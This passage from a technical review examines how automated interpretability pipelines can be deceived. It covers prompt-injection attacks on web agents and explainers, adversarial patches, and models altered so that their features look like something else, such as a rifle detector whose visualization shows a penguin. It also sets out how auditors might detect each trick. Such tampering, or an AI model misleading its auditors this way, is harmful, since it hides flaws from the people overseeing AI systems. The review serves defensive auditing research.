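Warning the model is the easiest defense to implement, but it performed worst. Cao and colleagues added a defensive instruction to the agents' system prompts, the directions a model receives before the user's request. Attacks then succeeded less often for some combinations of model and website and more often for others, with no significant effect overall.

They credit Anthropic's training and additional protections for the lower attack success rates of its computer-use agents, which stayed below 60% while browser agents often reached 100%. The table above casts doubt on this explanation. Sonnet 3.7 resisted attacks better on Amazon as a computer-use agent, but on Messenger it completed the planted task 46.2% of the time, compared with 16.7% as a browser agent. The two kinds of agent also faced different test cases and read pages differently. The Opus 4.6 results measure the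 effect of added safeguards more directly, showing that they reduced the attack success rate after 200 attempts by about a quarter.

Letting a model reason before it answers may make attacks slightly less likely to work. In the competition reruns, 30% of the selected attacks worked on Kimi K2 with reasoning and 35% without it.

Changing the image can be more effective. Heavy blur cut the success rate of harmful prompts from 18.0% to 0.7% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but only from 74.5% to 26.7% on Mistral-Large-3. Blurring a whole exemplar would also hide details the explainer needs, so an auditor would do better to blur only the text in the image and then measure the feature's activation again, as with misleading words.

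Dziemian and colleagues argue that training alone won't be enough, and recommend systems that keep untrusted material from controlling what an agent does. Cao and colleagues suggest limiting access to files and the network, and using a second model to check each action against the user's request. Neither paper measures how well these designs work. They should still suit labeling pipelines, because an explainer only has to request images and activations and write a description. Its code can run on a machine with no network connection and no other files. The pipeline can also copy the activations directly from the subject model into the auditor's report, so that an explainer that has obeyed a planted instruction can't change the numbers that contradict its description.

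## Adversarial patches as exemplars

An adversarial patch is a small, often conspicuous region whose colors an attacker has optimized to dominate a model's response to the whole image. A patch can raise a feature's activation and so place the image among the feature's exemplars, whereas text written on an image can lower the activation and keep the image out.

Brown, Mané and colleagues introduced the idea in *Adversarial Patch* (2017). They photographed a banana on a table, and the VGG16 classifier labeled the picture "banana" with 97% confidence. When they put a printed sticker beside the banana, the label changed to "toaster" with 99% confidence.

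### How a patch differs from an invisible change

The perturbations used on unit 191 shifted pixels by a few brightness steps, and the attacker computed a separate one for each photograph. A patch replaces a few percent of the pixels completely and leaves the rest alone. One patch can work on almost any photograph, because the attacker optimizes it on many at once:

patch = the p that maximizes the average of log P(toaster | photograph with p pasted in)

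At each step, the attacker pastes the current patch into new, randomly chosen photographs at random positions, sizes and rotations, then adjusts its pixels to make "toaster" more probable on average. The patch's effect can't depend on any particular background, because the background keeps changing.

Brown and colleagues suggest that the patch works because classifiers learn from photographs with one correct label each, which trains them to detect the most prominent object. The patch is more prominent than any real object. A picture of a real toaster, pasted in the same way, was much less effective.

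To target a feature, an attacker would replace the log-probability in the formula with the feature's activation. The resulting patch is very close to a feature visualization, an image researchers compute to see what a feature responds to. The main difference is that the patch has to fit inside an existing photograph.

### Five cats displace five buses

Suppose a pipeline keeps five exemplars for the bus neuron. The developer takes five photographs of cats from the probing set and adds a patch optimized for that neuron to each. With invented activations:

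| Photograph | Original activation | Activation in the doctored set | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat on a sofa | 0.1 | 14.2 | 1 |
| Cat in a garden | 0.0 | 13.8 | 2 |
| Cat at a window | 0.2 | 13.1 | 3 |
| Kitten in a basket | 0.1 | 12.6 | 4 |
| Cat on a rug | 0.1 | 11.9 | 5 |
| Double-decker bus | 9.1 | 9.1 | 6 |
| City bus | 8.9 | 8.9 | 7 |
| School bus | 8.7 | 8.7 | 8 |
| School bus in snow | 8.4 | 8.4 | 9 |
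| Coach on a highway | 8.2 | 8.2 | 10 |

The explainer now gets five pictures of cats and none of buses. It might write "cats", which is false, or "a swirling multicolored pattern", which is true of the exemplars and would alert an auditor. If the pipeline masks everything except the most active region, the explainer will probably receive little besides the patch. The patch would also be the obvious thing to describe if the five backgrounds had nothing in common. A developer who wants the label "cats" therefore needs matching backgrounds and a pipeline that shows whole pictures.

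A person who looked at the exemplars would notice the patches immediately. But people may never look at them, because a single layer with 131,072 features and five exemplars per feature produces 655,360 exemplars.

Averaging activations over the whole picture, as most pipelines do, makes the attack harder. A bus that fills 60% of the frame and produces an activation of 15.2 at each of those positions gives an average of 0.6 × 15.2 ≈ 9.1. If a patch covering 5% of the frame affected only its own positions, it would need an activation of 9.1 / 0.05 = 182 there to match that average, twelve times the bus's activation. In practice, the deeper layers of a network combine information from much of the picture, so a patch can raise activations well beyond its edges. A pipeline that ranks pictures by their single highest activation lacks the protection that averaging provides.

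Scoring the label "cats" on clean photographs would show that it is wrong, since ordinary cats barely activate the neuron. Looking further down the ranking would also help, because the next five pictures are all buses. *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots* (2024) reports that sampling more widely from the top of the ranking often recovered the original concept after a different attack, which altered the model and so changed its nine top-ranked images. The developer could respond to wider sampling by patching fifty cats instead of five.

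Nobody appears to have tried this attack on a labeling pipeline, though some of the material for it exists. *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*, a 2022 paper on explaining classifiers to people, added a toaster patch covering 5% of the picture to all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, the set from which MAIA takes its exemplars. Mixing a few of the patched images into a clean copy of the set would be an easy first test. The patches target the toaster class, not a chosen neuron, so the test would suit neurons that help ResNet-50 recognize toasters.

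### Patches that dictate a caption

An attacker can also aim a patch at the explainer. *CaptionFool* (Parekh, 2026) attacks BLIP, a model that writes captions. BLIP divides a picture into squares 16 pixels wide. The attack finds the squares that receive the most attention across a batch of photographs, then optimizes one pattern for them until BLIP writes a chosen caption, such as "a picture of a balloon". For harmless words, changing seven squares, about 1.2% of the picture, worked on an average of 94% of unseen photographs. Five squares worked on 84% and three on 52%. The attack requires BLIP's parameters, and Parekh didn't test it on other models.

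*Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (Bai, Iyer and colleagues, 2024) presents Describe-and-Dissect, a labeling pipeline that also uses BLIP as its explainer. BLIP captions each exemplar separately, and GPT-3.5 summarizes what most of the captions share into five candidate labels. A developer could change seven squares in each picture and leave the buses in place. This would probably change the neuron's activation little, but if every caption mentioned a balloon, the captions would share little else for GPT-3.5 to summarize.

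The pipeline's last step generates ten pictures for each candidate label and measures the neuron's activation on them. This is a limited defense because it only ranks the candidates against one another. If all five mention balloons, the pipeline will still choose a balloon label. The score also depends partly on how closely the generated pictures resemble the exemplars, so doctored exemplars could influence the test.

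This is an inference from two separate papers, and the combination might fail. The pipeline adds close-up crops of active regions to its probing images. Cropping would move or remove the seven squares in Parekh's pattern, which was designed for fixed positions.

*Attacking Hard-Label Large Vision-Language Models with Model-Sensitive Adversarial Patch Designs* (Ai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that needs less access, because it uses only a model's written answers. The method divides a picture into 49 squares, blanks each in turn to see how much the answer changes, and then alters up to four of the most sensitive squares by trial and error. Most experiments capped the change at 16/255, so these patches are much fainter than a sticker.

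The main target answer was "Unknown", which would suit a developer who wants a feature to look meaningless. On ImageNet pictures, the answers' similarity to "Unknown" rose from 0.42–0.50 to 0.80–0.88 on four open models, and reached 0.76 on GPT-4V and 0.77 on Claude 3.5. These scores don't measure how often the models answered "Unknown". The number of queries needed is also unclear. Ai and colleagues report 100 to 300 per picture, but their stated settings allow 100 rounds of 200 trials for each square. Making one patch work on every picture was much harder, so an attacker might need a separate patch for each exemplar.

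Those two commercial models are now old, and the closest evidence for current ones comes from image perturbations without a patch. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports an average success rate of 66.7% on five models, including Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. Patches, which are confined to one region, may succeed less often.

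Patches can also transfer between models. In *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026) put patches on simulated bus shelters and billboards to make three driving models recommend dangerous actions. Patches designed for one model kept 73–91% of their effectiveness on the others. The researchers attribute this partly to the models' similar image encoders. Many explainers also use encoders related to CLIP, so patches may transfer between them too.

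### An attack on the label, but true evidence about the feature

The patched cat pictures do activate the bus neuron, so whether they count as false evidence depends on what the auditor wants to know. "Buses" correctly describes the neuron's behavior on ordinary photographs, but "buses, and this swirling pattern" better describes everything that can activate it. If the neuron helped determine what a security camera ignored, the auditor would want to know about the pattern, and deleting the patched pictures as contamination would remove the evidence of it.

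Some researchers make adversarial patches to learn about the classifiers they fool. Ordinary patches are hard to learn from because they often look like noise. Casper, Nadeau and colleagues therefore optimized the internal activations of an image generator instead of the pixels, which tends to produce recognizable shapes (*Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, 2022). One patch that made a classifier mistake bees for flies contained colored circles.

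To test whether the patch worked through its circles or through fine detail that people overlook, the researchers pasted an ordinary photograph of a traffic light onto a picture of a bee. The classifier went from 55% confidence in "bee" to 97% confidence in "fly". A traffic light shares the circles but not the patch's fine detail, so the circles probably mattered. The evidence is limited because the researchers chose the objects by hand, tried up to ten for most attacks, and showed the six photographs out of 50 on which pasting worked best.

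An auditor could use the same test on a suspicious exemplar. If natural objects that resemble the patch also activate the feature, the label should describe that resemblance. If only the exact patch activates it, the auditor has found a vulnerability but learned little about what the feature normally detects.

Accurate descriptions can also help an attacker. *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2024) described each neuron by the words that best match its effect, through later layers, on CLIP's output. Many neurons combined unrelated concepts, such as yachts and convertibles. The researchers looked for concepts that shared neurons with a wrong answer, had a language model describe scenes containing them, and had an image generator draw the scenes.

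About 23% of the dog pictures made this way fooled CLIP into choosing "deer". For four other pairs of classes, the rate was between 5% and 8%. With random neurons, it was about 1% or less. The success rates are low partly because the test is demanding, since the pictures are whole scenes without any optimized pixels. Such pictures would look unremarkable in a probing set.

### Can synthetic pictures reveal a planted trigger?

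If patches are evidence about a model, they should help people find behavior that someone has hidden in it. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* by planting 12 triggers in an image classifier. Four were small inserted pictures, such as a smiley face. Four were styles applied to the whole image, such as the look of jellybeans. The other four were natural objects, such as a fork, which made the classifier label the image "cicada".

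Nine tools then generated pictures meant to reveal each trigger, without access to any images containing it. People saw the results and chose the trigger from eight options. Each tool had 100 participants, as did a survey combining all nine. The percentages of correct answers, averaged over each kind of trigger, were:

| Tool | Inserted pictures | Styles | Natural objects | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
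| Feature-level patches | 51 | 12 | 80 | 47 |
| Ordinary adversarial patches | 48 | 18 | 25 | 30 |
| Visualizing the output neuron (better of two versions) | 62 | 6 | 45 | 37 |
| Visualizing internal neurons (better of two versions) | 29 | 10 | 33 | 24 |
| All nine tools together | 58 | 8 | 81 | 49 |

Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. Feature-level patches were the best single tool, but they rarely revealed a style. People using all nine tools together did worse than chance on styles, so the pictures must have misled them.

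The weak results for internal neurons matter most for labeling pipelines, which usually describe those neurons. These results don't show that labels would be wrong, because the participants had to find a trigger, and a network may spread its response to a trigger over many neurons.

CLIP did worse than the people it replaced. Its average confidence in the correct answer was at most 21% for any tool. CLIP is far weaker than current explainers, so someone should repeat the test with a newer model. Even without an attacker, an explainer that misreads synthetic pictures would miss the evidence they contain.

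### Where a feature is active and what makes it fire

A vision transformer's attention layers move information around the image, so a feature can be active in one place because of something in another. A heatmap or mask of where the feature is most active may therefore fail to expose a patch.

Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, found a feature in a CLIP model that they call "Despair". In one picture it was most active on the background floor, but spilled pills elsewhere in the picture caused it to activate. The feature fired only when spilled pills appeared together with a frowning face. A mask that kept only the most active region would show the explainer just the floor.

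Their method, Causal Feature Explanation, works backward through the network from a feature's activation and scores each part of the image by how much it contributed. To check these scores, they added pieces of the original image to a blank one. The feature's activation recovered faster when they followed the causal ranking than when they added the most active pieces first.

Most features don't show this mismatch. Han and colleagues inspected the first 100 features in each layer by hand and found few mismatches before layer 9. The share peaked at about 14% in layer 22, mostly among abstract features. That figure is rough because it rests on 100 features and a subjective judgment. Still, pipelines often label features from late layers, where mismatches are most common.

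An attacker could try to create such a mismatch deliberately. An adversarial patch in one corner of an image might raise a feature's activation on an area of sky in another, and the mask would then hide the patch and show the sky. If this happened in all five exemplars, the explainer might write "blue skies" without receiving the patches that caused the activation. This is untested, but the patch's objective doesn't require the activation to rise where the patch is.

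Causal heatmaps should help, but auditors have reason not to rely on them alone. In the planted-trigger study, Casper, Li and colleagues also tested 16 tools for highlighting important regions on pictures that already contained a trigger. Most struggled to locate the trigger better than a simple edge detector. They reported no results for the causal method, which may do better because it explains a feature's activation instead of a classifier's answer.

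As in the test for written words, the auditor can measure the activation after covering the suspicious region, and again after pasting that region onto an unrelated photograph. In a photo of a cat with an adversarial patch, covering the cat might lower the activation only from 14.2 to 14.0, while covering the patch might lower it to 0.1. These measurements don't depend on how the explainer interprets the picture or where the heatmap is brightest.

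## Models altered so that their features look like something else

A developer can alter the model instead of the images, so that the pictures auditors use to understand one of its features show something else. The altered model can still do its ordinary task almost as well as before.

Much of the research on such models concerns optimized feature visualizations, which are images that a program adjusts from random noise until they strongly activate a feature. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) still recommends these images for safety audits and for transparency toward regulators, although it assesses their quality only through visual inspection.

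### A feather detector that looks like a donut detector

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, added a small group of units, which they call a fooling circuit, to an image classifier named Inception-V1. Suppose a developer wants to disguise unit F, which responds to feathers. The circuit also uses D, an existing unit that responds to donuts, and E, a small added classifier that outputs 1 for a natural image and 0 for a visualization in progress. Three more units combine them:

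B = max(0, D − kE)

C = max(0, F − k(1 − E))

A = B + C

Here k is a number larger than any activation, and A is the unit the auditor examines. With k = 100 and invented activations:

| Input | F (feathers) | D (donuts) | E | B | C | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of feathers | 9 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Photograph of a donut | 0.5 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Noise turning into a visualization | 0.3 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

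A copies F on photographs, but it copies D while the program is generating a visualization. The program can therefore raise A only by making the picture more like a donut.

The added classifier was right 99.49% of the time. Its task is easy because visualizations start as noise and never come to resemble photographs. When the team disguised every unit in the last layer, accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. On photographs of objects outside the ImageNet classes, the altered network gave the same prediction as the original 98.6% of the time. When the team replaced D with a custom unit, the visualizations showed the Mona Lisa.

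A second method needs no classifier, because optimized pictures usually produce much larger activations than photographs do. It adds units that stay at zero on every photograph and take over only when activations go beyond the range photographs produce. After this change, all 512 units in one layer of a ResNet-50 had nearly identical visualizations, and the network's accuracy did not change.

Geirhos and colleagues suspect that such tampering is rarely plausible in practice. They built these networks mainly to show that optimized and natural images can take different paths through a network, and then asked whether this also happens in unaltered networks.

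### Different paths through an ordinary network

To find out, they made visualizations for ten classes in an unaltered Inception-V1 and ran them back through the network. At each layer, they compared the activations with those from photographs of the same class. They scaled the similarity so that 1 is typical of two photographs of the same class and 0 is typical of photographs of different classes.

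In the first two-thirds of the network, the visualizations scored around 0, meaning that a visualization of the "cat" unit was about as similar to a photograph of a cat as a photograph of a pizza would be. Similarity rose only in the last third, close to the unit the visualization was made to activate.

To check whether any unusual picture would score badly, the team repeated the comparison with photographs of objects that belong to no ImageNet class. Two such photographs of the same kind of object still matched each other far better than visualizations matched ordinary photographs, except in the last few layers. Unfamiliar content alone doesn't explain the result, though visualizations may be much stranger than any photograph.

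*Feature Accentuation* (2024) found the same gap for conventional visualizations and proposed generating the picture from a photograph instead of from noise. On average, its pictures followed the natural path more closely than natural images of the class did, partly because the method penalizes pictures whose internal activations differ from those of the starting photograph.

Older visualization methods can produce pictures that the network itself misclassifies. Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, made pictures for the class units of a ResNet-50 and had the same network classify them. It correctly classified 21% and 29% of the pictures from two established methods, compared with 99.9% from their own method, which imitates the activation patterns of real reference images. For a unit inside the network, the reference images are the image patches that activate it most, so someone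 who had manipulated the unit's exemplars could probably influence this kind of visualization too.

An explanation can pass the path test and still be misleading. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a unit that detects grass in a network trained on photographs of cows in fields. A realistic picture of a cow on grass would pass, but the auditor would still think the unit detects cows.

### Two neurons with the same maximum

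A better optimizer wouldn't remove the underlying problem, because knowing which input maximizes a function reveals very little about the function's other values unless one already knows a lot about it.

Suppose an image is a single pixel with brightness x, from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and two neurons respond to it. Neuron 1 stays at 0 up to half brightness, then rises steadily to 10 at full brightness. Neuron 2 rises steadily to 10 at half brightness, then stays there.

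| Brightness x | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Neuron 2 | 0 | 5 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Both neurons activate most on a white pixel and least on a black one, so an auditor who knows only these extremes can't tell them apart. Yet at brightness x = 0.5, one neuron's activation is 0 and the other's is 10. Any guess at that brightness is off by at least 5 for one of them, so no rule can guarantee a smaller error than guessing 5 at every brightness, which is never off by more than 5.

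Geirhos and colleagues prove that this holds generally. For almost any function, there is another with the same extremes that defeats whatever rule the auditor uses. Knowing that the function is a neural network, or that it never decreases, as with both neurons here, doesn't help. Knowing that the neuron's response to brightness is a straight line would help, because the two extremes would then determine every value between them. But for real images, which have many thousands of pixel values, even knowing that the response is linear wouldn't always be enough.

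These are worst-case results, and the paper does not establish how often ordinary training produces such misleading functions. Earlier experiments with people suggest that visualizations are typically more informative than this. Participants who saw visualizations of a unit did better than chance at picking which of two photographs activated it strongly, although natural exemplars helped them more.

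The argument also applies to exemplars, because two neurons can share their top five or ten images and respond differently to all others. Scoring a description on other images helps because it measures the neuron's response away from its maximum activation.

### Changing which photographs rank highest

In *Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization*, Nanfack, Fulleringer and colleagues (2023) altered a model's exemplars by fine-tuning the model (training it further). One part of the training goal kept the model's predictions the same, while another changed which ImageNet photographs activated its neurons most.

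The "push-down" attack lowered each channel's activations on its top ten images. When applied to every channel in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, it replaced all the original top images for the channels shown in the paper, and the model's accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point. The "push-up" attack raised the channels' activations on 100 photographs of goldfish. Many channels then had some goldfish among their top ten images, and some had only goldfish.

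On average, channels kept much of their image ranking below the top. The average rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between a channel's activations before and after the model was altered was 0.53 for push-down and 0.65 for push-up, so roughly 77% and 83% of image pairs kept their order, compared with 50% for a random reshuffle. Channels differed widely, and at least one channel's ranking was almost completely scrambled.

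The researchers checked whether the attack had simply moved a channel's old role to a neighboring channel and found little sign of it. If it had, the new exemplars would have accurately represented the rearranged network.

A third attack, "fairwashing", is closer to what a dishonest developer might want. The team used MILAN's descriptions to find 200 neurons related to people, then fine-tuned the network so that these neurons responded more similarly to men and women. The neurons' exemplars became more balanced by gender. For one neuron, the ratio of the less common gender to the more common one among its top 30 images almost doubled. But the classifier's predictions stayed nearly as biased as before. The gap between how often it recognized male and female baseball players fell only from 77 percentage points to 73.

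Optimized visualizations barely changed under push-down and push-up. One channel's visualization still suggested cats when most of its exemplars were goldfish.

### Changing optimized pictures by fine-tuning

An auditor could spot the parts that the fooling circuit adds to a standard network design. *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots* achieves a similar effect by fine-tuning alone. The fine-tuning changes a feature's activations in the region the optimizer crosses from random noise to a chosen target picture, and is meant to preserve them everywhere else.

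In a ResNet-50, the attack made the visualization of the "wolf spider" neuron resemble a Dalmatian. The visualization reproduced the dog's eyes and spots but not the composition of the target photograph. The model's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 75.1%, and the neuron still separated wolf spiders from other images almost perfectly.

In a second, more worrying experiment, the researchers built a weapon detector on CLIP and trained it to classify assault rifles as harmless. Before the attack, the relevant feature's visualization clearly showed a rifle, which could have led an auditor to the flaw. Afterwards it showed a penguin. The detector still let every rifle through and caught 98.0% of other weapons, down from 99.3%. The attack did leave a trace. A random penguin photograph now activated the feature more than a random photograph of something else 62% of the time, up from 50%.

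Bigger networks were easier to disguise. Making a "cat" neuron look like a goldfish lowered accuracy by 51 percentage points in the smallest network tested, but by only about two in the largest.

*From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits* (Nanfack, Eickenberg and Belilovsky, 2024) presents ProxPulse, an attack that changes both exemplars and optimized pictures. It raises activations in a small neighborhood around chosen target images, and the optimizer then finds that neighborhood. After the attack, almost every channel in AlexNet's last convolutional layer had the same visualization, and most shared the same exemplars. About 87% of image pairs kept their order in that layer. Only about 36% did in the layer before it, so the attack probably changed what those channels do as well as how they look.

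| Attack | Network | Optimized picture | Exemplars | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fooling circuit | Inception-V1 | Replaced | Nearly the same | 69.1% | 68.7% |
| Push-up | AlexNet | Nearly the same | Often goldfish | 56.5% | 56.3% |
| Gradient Slingshots | ResNet-50 | Replaced | Mostly the same | 76.1% | 75.1% |
| ProxPulse | AlexNet | Replaced | Replaced | 56.5% | 56.0% |

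### How an auditor might notice

Accuracy is a poor warning sign, since an auditor who never saw the original model can't know that it scored half a point higher. Comparing a feature's optimized picture with its exemplars is more promising. After the Gradient Slingshots attacks, about 91 of the rifle feature's top 100 images and 72 of the wolf spider neuron's were the same as before. None of the rifle feature's top 100 showed a penguin, so they would obviously not match its penguin visualization. The same comparison would also expose the goldfish manipulation.

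This check would also raise false alarms. Optimized pictures from unaltered networks are often hard to read, and the ResNet-50 in the *VITAL* experiments misclassified most of the pictures made with older methods. A mismatch therefore justifies a closer look but doesn't prove tampering.

The comparison fails against ProxPulse because the attack changes both kinds of picture together. An auditor can still notice that hundreds of channels look alike if ProxPulse alters a whole layer, but a developer with one feature to hide could alter only that one. The auditor could also try pruning the model. When Nanfack and colleagues kept only the 30% of parameters that mattered most to one altered channel, its original visualization came back. They then designed another attack, CircuitBreaker, that changes which parameters appear to matter. It worked on single channels but less well on several at once.

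Geirhos and colleagues expect this pattern to continue. An auditor could defeat their silent units by stopping the optimizer before activations become extreme, and a developer who anticipated that could adjust the units. Models meant to be interpretable by design can also be manipulated. In *Birds look like cars*, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) altered networks that explain each decision with stored example images, so that the examples were misleading.

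An auditor could also search the weights for signs of editing. For language models, *Lazare, veni foras* (2026) reports defenses that, without a clean copy for comparison, flagged 91.4% of edited models and 9.7% of unedited ones. If one model in 100 had been edited, about nine in ten flags would be false alarms.

### Explainers that experiment and explainers that only look

None of these attack papers ran an automated explainer on the altered features. For attacks that change a feature's exemplars, the untested step is small, because most explainers take exemplars as input. For instance, the pipeline in *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) writes a description from at most five top-activating samples, then tests it on held-out positive samples and random negatives.

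Gradient Slingshots and the fooling circuit would hardly affect a pipeline that never uses optimized images, but they would mislead an explainer that relied only on those images. Push-up would probably fool the first pipeline. The explainer would describe the feature as "goldfish", and if the held-out positives were also chosen for high activation, they would include more goldfish and confirm the description.

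An agent that runs its own experiments, such as MAIA, might do no better. It would generate pictures of goldfish, and the neuron would probably fire on them, because push-up also raised the activations of other images that shared traits with the goldfish. The label "goldfish" would be true but incomplete, like "knives" for the neuron that also detected hooded tops. To find what else the neuron detects, the agent would have to look at photographs further down the ranking, where much of the original order remains.

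Experiments on individual neurons could also miss fairwashing. An agent that generated matching pictures of men and women might correctly find that a neuron responds to both about equally. The classifier's predictions would still be biased, so the auditor would have to measure them separately for each group.

The effect of ProxPulse is harder to predict. It raises activations close to particular target images, and a newly generated picture of the same subject may not be close enough. If so, the agent's first hypothesis would fail when tested, whereas an explainer with a fixed set of exemplars would have no evidence against that hypothesis.

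Experiments usually help an interpretability agent, but a modified fooling circuit could make them mislead it. The proof behind the circuit requires only two kinds of input that a classifier can tell apart, so a developer could train unit E to recognize generated images instead of unfinished visualizations. The disguised unit would then respond to feathers in photographs and to donuts in the images the agent generated. An explainer that only read the exemplars would correctly write "feathers", while the agent's correct hypothesis would fail every test. Nobody appears to have built such a circuit. An auditor could guard against it by testing the agent's conclusions on real photographs that the developer has never seen.

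## Explaining features without showing images

Misleading words, planted instructions and patches all reach the explainer through pictures, so an auditor might prefer a method that doesn't show it any. Ferrando and colleagues add a feature's direction to a vision model while it processes a blank picture, then prompt the model to describe the picture. Natural language autoencoders turn activations directly into text, although so far only for language models. Neither method uses exemplars, so doctored exemplars can't mislead it. However, both methods build the explainer from the system under audit.

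### Steering over a blank picture

Ferrando and colleagues give a plain white picture to the image encoder of a vision-language model, such as Google's Gemma 3. At one layer, they change the activation h at every position:

h → h + αd

Here d is the feature's direction and α sets how strongly to add it. The language model that reads the encoder's output then has to describe, in one sentence, the element the image highlights. If d is the direction for buses, the model should describe something like a bus, even though the picture is white. Black pictures and random noise worked about as well.

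The method needs no probing set to produce an explanation, but the directions it explains come from a sparse autoencoder that the team trained on 1.28 million ImageNet images. An attacker could try to tamper with those images, but would probably have to alter far more than the 15 exemplars that MAIA receives.

To score an explanation, the team generated pictures from it and calculated how often one of these pictures activated the feature more strongly than a random photograph did. This measure, called AUROC, is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect result.

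| Method | Gemma 3, middle layer | Gemma 3, later layer | InternVL3, middle layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering alone | 0.675 | 0.773 | 0.655 |
| Exemplars with heatmaps | 0.791 | 0.857 | 0.775 |
| Both combined | 0.838 | 0.908 | 0.833 |

Steering alone is clearly the weakest of the three, but it still extracts real information. In a separate test on 1,000 Gemma features, it scored 0.691, compared with 0.439 for adding random directions of the same length. Explanations also improved steadily as the language model grew from 4 to 12 to 27 billion parameters.

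However, when the team showed the largest model the white picture without adding any direction, it described a stylized bird in flight. The two smaller models correctly described a blank space. An auditor who relied on the largest model would need to know what it describes when no direction is added. Otherwise, some features might get labels that come from the explainer alone.

### Backgrounds mistaken for animals

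Exemplars can mislead an explainer even without an attacker, as with the carton neuron labelled "cat". Ferrando and colleagues noticed that this often happened with features for backgrounds. For one feature, the explanation from exemplars was "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms", while steering produced a description of intertwining branches with small, dark berries.

To measure the problem, they took the 300 features on which steering and exemplars differed most in how well their explanations matched the active regions of images. Gemma 3 then sorted every explanation into "background", "animal" or "other". The team counted how often another method turned a feature that steering had described as background into an animal:

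| Method | Gemma 3, heatmaps | Gemma 3, masks | InternVL3, heatmaps | InternVL3, masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Exemplars | 125 | 23 | 125 | 19 |
| Both combined | 116 | 12 | 117 | 13 |

The paper gives the 125 Gemma cases as 47.7%. This must be a misprint, because 125 of 300 is 41.7%, the percentage the paper gives for the same count on InternVL3.

These numbers make steering look better than the evidence warrants. Steering supplied the "background" descriptions that the other methods were compared with, so its own count was almost certain to be zero. The 300 features were also the ones where the methods disagreed most, so exemplars won't mislabel 41.7% of features in general. The stronger evidence for steering is that its background descriptions often matched the regions where these features were active, and that the researchers read the descriptions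 and found many of them accurate.

A developer could cause the same error deliberately by choosing photographs in which a harmless object appears beside whatever the feature detects. The choice of photographs would not affect steering. Masks would also help, since they cut the Gemma count from 125 to 23.

Combining the two methods barely reduced the error with heatmaps, from 125 to 116. The explainer still sees the exemplars and apparently mostly relies on them. The combined method has the best AUROC on non-adversarial images, but it might be almost as vulnerable to adversarial images as exemplars alone.

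### Disagreement as a warning

An auditor can get more protection by producing the two explanations separately and comparing them. Ferrando and colleagues used a language model to measure how similar in meaning each feature's two explanations were. When they kept only features with more similar explanations, the average AUROC of the exemplar explanations rose in both Gemma 3 and InternVL3. Low similarity therefore suggests that a label may be wrong.

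They ran no adversarial test, and nobody appears to have published one since. If the method works as intended, the attacks from earlier sections might give these results:

| Attack | From exemplars | From steering | Warning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "AMBULANCE" painted on every bus | "ambulances" | "buses" | Yes |
| Patched cats displace the buses | "cats" | "buses" | Yes |
| Hooded people removed from the probing set | "knives" | "knives", "hoods" or both | Perhaps |
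| Language model retrained to misdescribe the feature | "trees" | "trees" | No |

The same language model writes both explanations in the last row, as it did in most of the paper's experiments. Using another developer's model for the exemplars would probably produce a warning in that row too.

False alarms would be common because steering often gives wrong labels even without an attack. Suppose an attacker has corrupted 10 of 100 labels, and steering matches 60 of the 90 correct labels and 1 of the 10 false ones. The auditor can then accept 61 labels, of which only one is false, but must check the other 39, of which 30 are correct. That extra checking is worthwhile for 100 features, but for 131,072 features the same rate would leave about 51,000 labels to check.

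Exemplars show what activates a feature, while steering shows how the language model interprets the feature once it is active. These depend on separate sets of weights in a sparse autoencoder. One set calculates the feature's activation, and the other supplies the steering direction d. Ordinary training keeps the two sets consistent because the autoencoder has to reconstruct the original activations, but an auditor who accepts an autoencoder from the developer can't be sure that they still match.

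### An explainer the auditor can't easily replace

An auditor using exemplars can choose any vision-language model as the explainer, but steering requires a language model trained to take this encoder's activations as input. Usually only the developer has one. Plain image classifiers have no language model attached, so steering doesn't apply to them without extra training.

A dishonest developer could exploit this by fine-tuning the language model to describe one direction as something harmless. The model would only have to behave differently when shown a white picture with the same vector added everywhere. It should be able to tell this from a photograph easily, much as the fooling circuit's classifier could easily recognize unfinished visualizations. This attack is untested. An auditor could make it harder by also adding the direction to ordinary photographs, or by training a new language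 model to read the encoder, though training one would be expensive.

The best evidence on whether we can trust explainers built from the subject model comes from language models, where researchers have been building such explainers on a larger scale.

### Turning activations into text

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a method that Anthropic has used to audit its own models. It starts with three copies of a language model. The first stays unchanged and reads some text, while the researchers record its activation h at one word. The second, the verbalizer, receives h and writes a few short paragraphs, z. The third, the reconstructor, sees only z and tries to work out what h was. Training adjusts the verbalizer and the reconstructor to minimize

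loss = average of ‖h − reconstructor(z)‖²

A description counts as good if the reconstructor can recover the activation from it. The usual score compares the reconstruction loss with the loss from always guessing the average activation. A score of 0 is no better than that guess, and 1 is a perfect reconstruction. The autoencoders in the paper score 0.6 to 0.8.

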